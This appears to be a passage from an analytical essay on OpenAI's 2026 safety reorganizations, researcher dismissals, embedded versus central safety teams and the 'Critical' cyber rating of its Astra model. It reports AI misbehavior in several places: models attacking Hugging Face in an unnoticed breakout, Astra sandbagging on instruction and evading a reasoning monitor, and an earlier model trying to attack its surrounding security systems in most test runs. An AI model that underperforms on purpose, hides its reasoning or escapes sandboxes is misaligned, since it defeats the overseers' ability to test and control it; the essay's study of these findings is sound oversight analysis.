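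Even that explanation has problems. If executives changed Preparedness mainly for appearances, they misjudged how it would look. A company does not want headlines about a disbanded risk team, a few weeks after a serious security incident, before it sells shares. Twelve executives had also left OpenAI during the year by Business Insider's count, which The Next Web cites, so investors are unlikely to have seen its leadership as stable.

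Competition is a more convincing motive for the wider reorganization. Anthropic's annualized revenue was an estimated $47 billion in August, ahead of OpenAI's. A source told Axios that Brockman was building a leadership team he hoped would overtake Anthropic among business customers. Faster releases would help with that, and so would safety staff who work alongside the model builders and cause fewer late delays.

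Money may still have mattered indirectly. OpenAI's losses made a share sale more useful, and the coming sale gave executives another reason to simplify the company. But even if OpenAI had been profitable and had no plans to sell shares, the race with Anthropic would have given it a reason to merge safety with research. Strategic reorganization is therefore the most likely explanation for both summer changes.

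### The October dismissals

In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety and alignment researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It added that each had done so more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

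The researchers gave a different account. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details. Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations. He denied sharing its intellectual property and called the dismissals "pretextual".

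Wang's case concerned an executive's email account. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that Wang had received access for recruiting work and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department failed to do so. She later opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

Both sides agree that OpenAI cited the handling of information as its reason, but they disagree about whether the rules were clear and whether this was the real reason. According to the letter, internal policies on the Hugging Face investigation were still "being developed in real time". If so, that undermines OpenAI's claim that the policies were clear, at least for Korbak's work. Outsiders cannot judge much further without seeing the policies and the messages in question.

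This dispute is about the firing of three employees, not the dissolution of a team. OpenAI did not announce that it was ending any unit or task when it fired them, and their colleagues stayed. The firings could still contribute to a later dissolution if they led others to resign or made executives distrust a whole group. The three researchers warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to raise concerns, while a research leader at OpenAI wrote in an internal memo that the company does not fire people for raising concerns.

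The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. It has not done so thus far, and on 16 November it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organizations would begin assessing its safety work from inside the company. The announcement does not show why OpenAI fired the three, since a company can welcome outside assessors and still want to control which employees talk to them.

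## Checking whether the safety work continued

A company that dissolves a safety or responsible-AI team usually promises that the work will go on. The company most often justifies the change by saying that specialists do more good among the engineers than in a team of their own. That promise needs a separate check, because the company's motive for dissolving the team doesn't determine whether the work improves or suffers.

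### Central teams and embedded specialists

The best argument for embedding specialists is that they get involved earlier. A specialist in a product team hears about a feature while engineers are still choosing the data, rather than just before launch. The specialist also knows the product and can fix a small problem without writing a memo to another department. According to The Next Web, many security organisations have moved specialists into engineering teams for this reason and called it an improvement.

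The main argument against embedding is that specialists lose their independence. A specialist's new manager usually has to get the product out and decides the specialist's pay and promotion. If the manager's target is a launch date and the specialist's is fewer harms, the launch date will usually take priority. In 2025, Meta planned to go further by letting product teams confirm for themselves that they had met most risk requirements.

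Expertise can also disappear gradually. A lone biosecurity specialist among 20 engineers has no colleague who can check their work. When that person leaves, the manager may not know how to judge a replacement, or may hire another engineer instead.

Splitting specialists up by subject creates a further problem, because some risks affect all the others. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for catastrophic risks, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. In it, OpenAI warned that a model able to get past sandboxes and monitoring could compromise the company's ability to "track and mitigate all other risks". A discovery by the cyber specialists could therefore mean that the biologists' test results are unreliable. Somebody has to notice this, and a committee can if the specialists report to it.

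The two sides are partly arguing about different things, because early involvement depends on whom specialists work with, and independence depends on who sets their targets and who can overrule them. A company can have specialists work alongside engineers but report to someone else. After Microsoft closed its ethics and society team, it kept a central office that helped review sensitive uses. The risk is greatest when specialists move into product teams and nobody outside those teams can hold back a launch.

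### What responsible-AI workers have told researchers

For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed people working out how to handle ethics inside technology companies. They found that the commitment to ethics risked being absorbed by three older industry beliefs: meritocracy (the most capable people should decide), technological solutionism (technology can fix most problems) and market fundamentalism (the market is the best guide to what to build). A specialist embedded among colleagues who hold these beliefs seems more likely to adopt them than one on a central team. But a central team belongs to the same company, so separation offers only partial protection.

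For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) asked practitioners in industry which organizational structures helped or hindered responsible-AI work, what structures they wanted in future, and how a company could get there. The interviews were semi-structured, meaning the researchers prepared the topics but let people answer freely. One of the researchers, Rumman Chowdhury, was then at the consulting firm Accenture and later led Twitter's ML ethics team.

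*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, a study based on 25 interviews, suggests that ethics workers' formal authority matters more than which team they belong to. It concluded that companies' ethics policies had little connection with what happened in practice. Ethics workers had to rely on personal influence because their companies gave them little power, and they took considerable personal risks when they pushed for change. Those risks could be especially high for people from marginalized backgrounds. If staff already lack power in a central team, moving them to other teams may change less than supporters or critics of the move expect.

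Newer research has not settled the question. The 2026 review by Deng and colleagues found both more regular procedures and resistance from leaders. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) analysed what OpenAI's policy requires and what it merely allows, and concluded that it guarantees no risk mitigation practices. This kind of analysis can show what a policy leaves a company free to do, but not what the company will do.

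Interviews are good for finding out how a warning gets lost, who has to approve a change and why staff give up. They are poor evidence of how often these things happen, because the people who agree to talk are not a random sample. They also cannot show whether a product would have been safer if it had been reviewed differently. To test that, researchers would need to follow similar products through central and embedded review, and count how many problems each type of review found and how many of those the company fixed.

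Some of the researchers, including Chowdhury and Jacob Metcalf, also work in the field they study. Metcalf co-founded a consulting firm called Ethical Resolve, according to Stanford HAI's *Inescapable logics and unresolvable tensions*. Insiders know what to ask, but they may share their interviewees' view that companies undervalue the work. The product managers who overruled those interviewees would probably describe some of the events differently.

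### What to check six to twelve months later

Soon after a dissolution, old job advertisements are still online and some staff are working out their notice. After about six months, most people have settled into their new jobs and the company has usually released another product. Much more than a year after the dissolution, further reorganizations make it hard to tell which change had which effect.

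| Question | Where to look | Encouraging sign | Worrying sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who still does the work? | Job profiles, advertisements, authors of safety reports | Most specialists still work on the subject, and the company replaces leavers | Specialists now build product features, and their old posts stay empty |
| What do they publish? | Research papers and safety reports | Detailed results, including unflattering ones, by the day of release | Late or missing reports |
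| How long does testing take? | Outside testers' statements, dates in safety reports, employees | Testers have time to finish | Testers run out of time, although the models are more capable |
| Who can stop a release? | Published rules, and past delays | Someone outside the product team has delayed a launch | The only person who can stop a launch is the one who wants it |

A headcount is only part of the answer to the first question. Microsoft's responsible-AI workforce grew after the company closed its ethics team, but a larger staff does not necessarily have more say over launches.

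OpenAI dissolved Superalignment in May 2024, so the right time for this check was between November 2024 and May 2025. The Financial Times says Preparedness ended in late July 2026, so the period for checking it starts at the end of January 2027, and any earlier judgment is provisional.

### OpenAI in the spring of 2025

In April 2025, the evidence about OpenAI's safety work was mostly worrying. John Schulman, who led alignment, and Lilian Weng, who led safety, had left in the second half of 2024. Obsolete reported that OpenAI had moved Aleksander Mądry, the first head of Preparedness, to work on AI reasoning. A former employee said safety procedures were so compartmentalized that it was impossible to tell what the company had promised or who was working on it.

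In April 2025, 15 months before the reported breakup of Preparedness, a spokesperson told Obsolete that OpenAI had already distributed its preparedness work across several teams and put all governance under its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of staff. OpenAI may have brought some of the work back together, since it appointed a new head of Preparedness in February 2026. Even so, the July 2026 change looks more like a return to the 2025 arrangement than the sudden end of a unified team.

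That month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that such descriptions were not very fair and that the company's practices were still "really rigorous", but Obsolete quotes no testing times from the company. In the new version of its framework, published the same week, OpenAI wrote that it was releasing models more often and needed tests that could keep up. It planned to run automated tests on every model the framework covers and add slower expert studies where necessary.

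Testing can get faster without getting worse, because software can do in a day what once took people weeks. But experts still need time to look for dangers that nobody has written a test for, and a laboratory study of whether a model helps novices handle viruses takes as long as its experiments. It would therefore help to know which tests OpenAI shortened, as well as the total time.

OpenAI's record on publishing safety reports was mixed. It released GPT-4.1 without one the day before it released the new framework, arguing that the model was not a frontier model. It had also released its Deep Research tool weeks before publishing that tool's safety report. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the updated framework but criticized the company for quietly dropping a promise to test versions of its models that had extra training in risky subjects.

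None of this shows that ending Superalignment made testing worse, because the team researched how to control future models and did not run the tests before each launch. OpenAI still does that kind of research, which is a fairer measure of whether the team's work continued. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed. The company paused access and used the failures to build new tests.

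Some of the published results are unflattering. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on its newest model that September, describes an experiment in which researchers told Astra to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly 100% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried this unprompted, the company probably couldn't catch it reliably.

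Superalignment had planned similar research, but much of the recent work concerns models OpenAI is about to release. That focus is closer to what Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wanted in 2024 than to what Jan Leike wanted. The difference between the two approaches has narrowed as the models have improved, because current products pose some of the dangers Leike wanted to prepare for.

### Who rated Astra "Critical"

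OpenAI's framework has two levels of dangerous capability. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

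Astra was the first OpenAI model to receive that rating, shortly after the reported breakup of the Preparedness team.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| End of July | OpenAI breaks up Preparedness, according to the Financial Times; OpenAI denies it |
| 6 August | OpenAI concludes that it cannot rule out a Critical cyber rating for Astra |
| 7 August | It publishes this finding and pauses internal work on Astra that does not meet stricter security rules |
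| 18 August | It tells reporters about a two-week pause in some training |
| 28 August | It restarts a large training run |
| 1 September | It confirms the Critical rating |
| 3 September | It releases Astra |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes the first finding to internal tests and expert assessments but does not name the people who made the decision. Under the framework, specialists compile the test results in a report and the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, so the group probably made the rating. The system card is clearer about the launch, stating that the advisory group made a recommendation and OpenAI's leadership then determined that the safeguards were sufficient.

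OpenAI's rules in force since April 2025 give the final decision to the chief executive or someone the chief executive appoints, and the board can reverse it. The advisory group can only recommend, and leaders can decide without it. The rules do not mention the Preparedness team, which the 2023 version had made responsible for research, tests, forecasts and regular reports to the advisory group. The Next Web's statement that, before the breakup, "a named team owned that call" does not fit the 2025 rules.

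Under these rules, the Preparedness team had no veto over releases. Breaking it up could still have weakened the advice behind release decisions, because the advisory group depends on specialists to notice dangers and report them accurately.

The group has limited independence because OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and chair for one-year terms. Obsolete noted that OpenAI did not name the members when it published the rules. Sandhini Agarwal chaired the group in April 2025, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists her among several safety leaders who had recently left as of August 2026. It is unclear who chaired the group when it considered Astra.

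### What the rating changed

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. It encrypted copies of the model, restricted access to them and used software to monitor all of Astra's work, which on-call staff could stop. It also required the model to pass alignment tests before wider use inside the company. When OpenAI released Astra, it initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI had voluntarily told the White House about the delay.

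Similar monitoring now covers customers' use of Astra with software tools, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports how much computing power it uses. Using that much shows that the company is carrying out the monitoring in practice.

The rating does not fully explain the two-week training pause. OpenAI wrote on 1 September that it had paused the training to make its systems more secure after its models attacked Hugging Face. But Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company saying that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* names both the attack and the evidence about Astra, either of which might have been enough to cause a pause.

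OpenAI also seems to have followed its framework only loosely. The 2025 rules required it to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified the safeguards and security such a model needed. It paused the work that did not meet its new requirements but continued smaller projects under stricter controls. It had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but no new version seems to have appeared before Astra's release. OpenAI could reply that it set the necessary requirements as it went along, and that a complete halt would have added little safety.

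The evidence for the rating was strong, but not every test supported it. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a browser and an operating system to attack and let it work without advice. It broke into a test version of the browser after 29 hours, and into the official version 12 hours later. It took control of the operating system within 12 hours. But Irregular, an outside security company, saw no successful attacks on the best-protected targets in its own tests. OpenAI chose the stricter rating even though it meant a delay. This suggests that the company was not adjusting the result to speed up the launch. But a Critical rating also advertises how powerful a model is, and OpenAI was under close scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack.

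Testing time was still short for some outside testers. The UK AI Security Institute tested how well people could monitor Astra, but could not finish testing the model as an agent, and said that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. Astra was released only four weeks after the first Critical finding. That is longer than the "days" reported in 2025, but the figures are only roughly comparable because four weeks is the whole delay, not the time any one tester had.

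The evidence on Preparedness so far is therefore fairly encouraging about publication and the company's willingness to delay a model. It is less clear about staffing, and testing time remains a concern. Axios reports that Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, considered the pause a positive sign. She argued that companies should give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to. So far OpenAI has done so largely by choice, which means its executives could decide not to wait next time.

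### Why later results prove little about a reorganization

OpenAI's reported breakup of its risk team cannot have caused the Hugging Face attack, because the attack came first. There is also little reason to credit the new structure with the pause in August. The Critical finding came only about a week after the breakup and relied on a threshold OpenAI had written in 2025. Staff had probably also developed many of the tests and much of the expertise before July.

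Astra's safety results are also weak evidence about the effects of the reorganization. OpenAI tested whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI attributed Astra's better alignment to several long-running projects, which must have started well before the summer. Astra is also better at hiding its reasoning, but this is equally weak evidence against the reorganization because it may only reflect Astra's greater capability.

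A few months without a serious incident prove little, because such incidents are rare. Suppose they happen at random, on average twice a year. The chance of six months without one would be about 37% (e⁻¹) if the reorganization didn't change the risk, 61% if it halved the risk, and 14% if it doubled it. Six months without an incident would therefore be some evidence that the risk had not doubled, but very little evidence that it had fallen rather than stayed the same.

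More reported incidents can be a sign of better safety work. The Hugging Face breakout went on for months before anyone noticed. Now that OpenAI monitors its agents more closely, it should catch more misbehavior, even if the agents misbehave less often.

A more useful test is to trace individual warnings from the person who raised them to the person who acted on them. OpenAI's July account of the model built for long tasks makes this possible part of the way, because it describes how staff saw failures and the company paused access. Similar accounts in 2027, with dates and the responsible groups named, would show whether warnings still reach people who can stop a model.

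OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lists the head of Preparedness among the people who can propose changes to the company's risk rules. In it, OpenAI also promises to publish the reasons for any material update within 30 days. If the next version names someone else in place of the head of Preparedness, outsiders will have a better idea of who took over the team's responsibilities.
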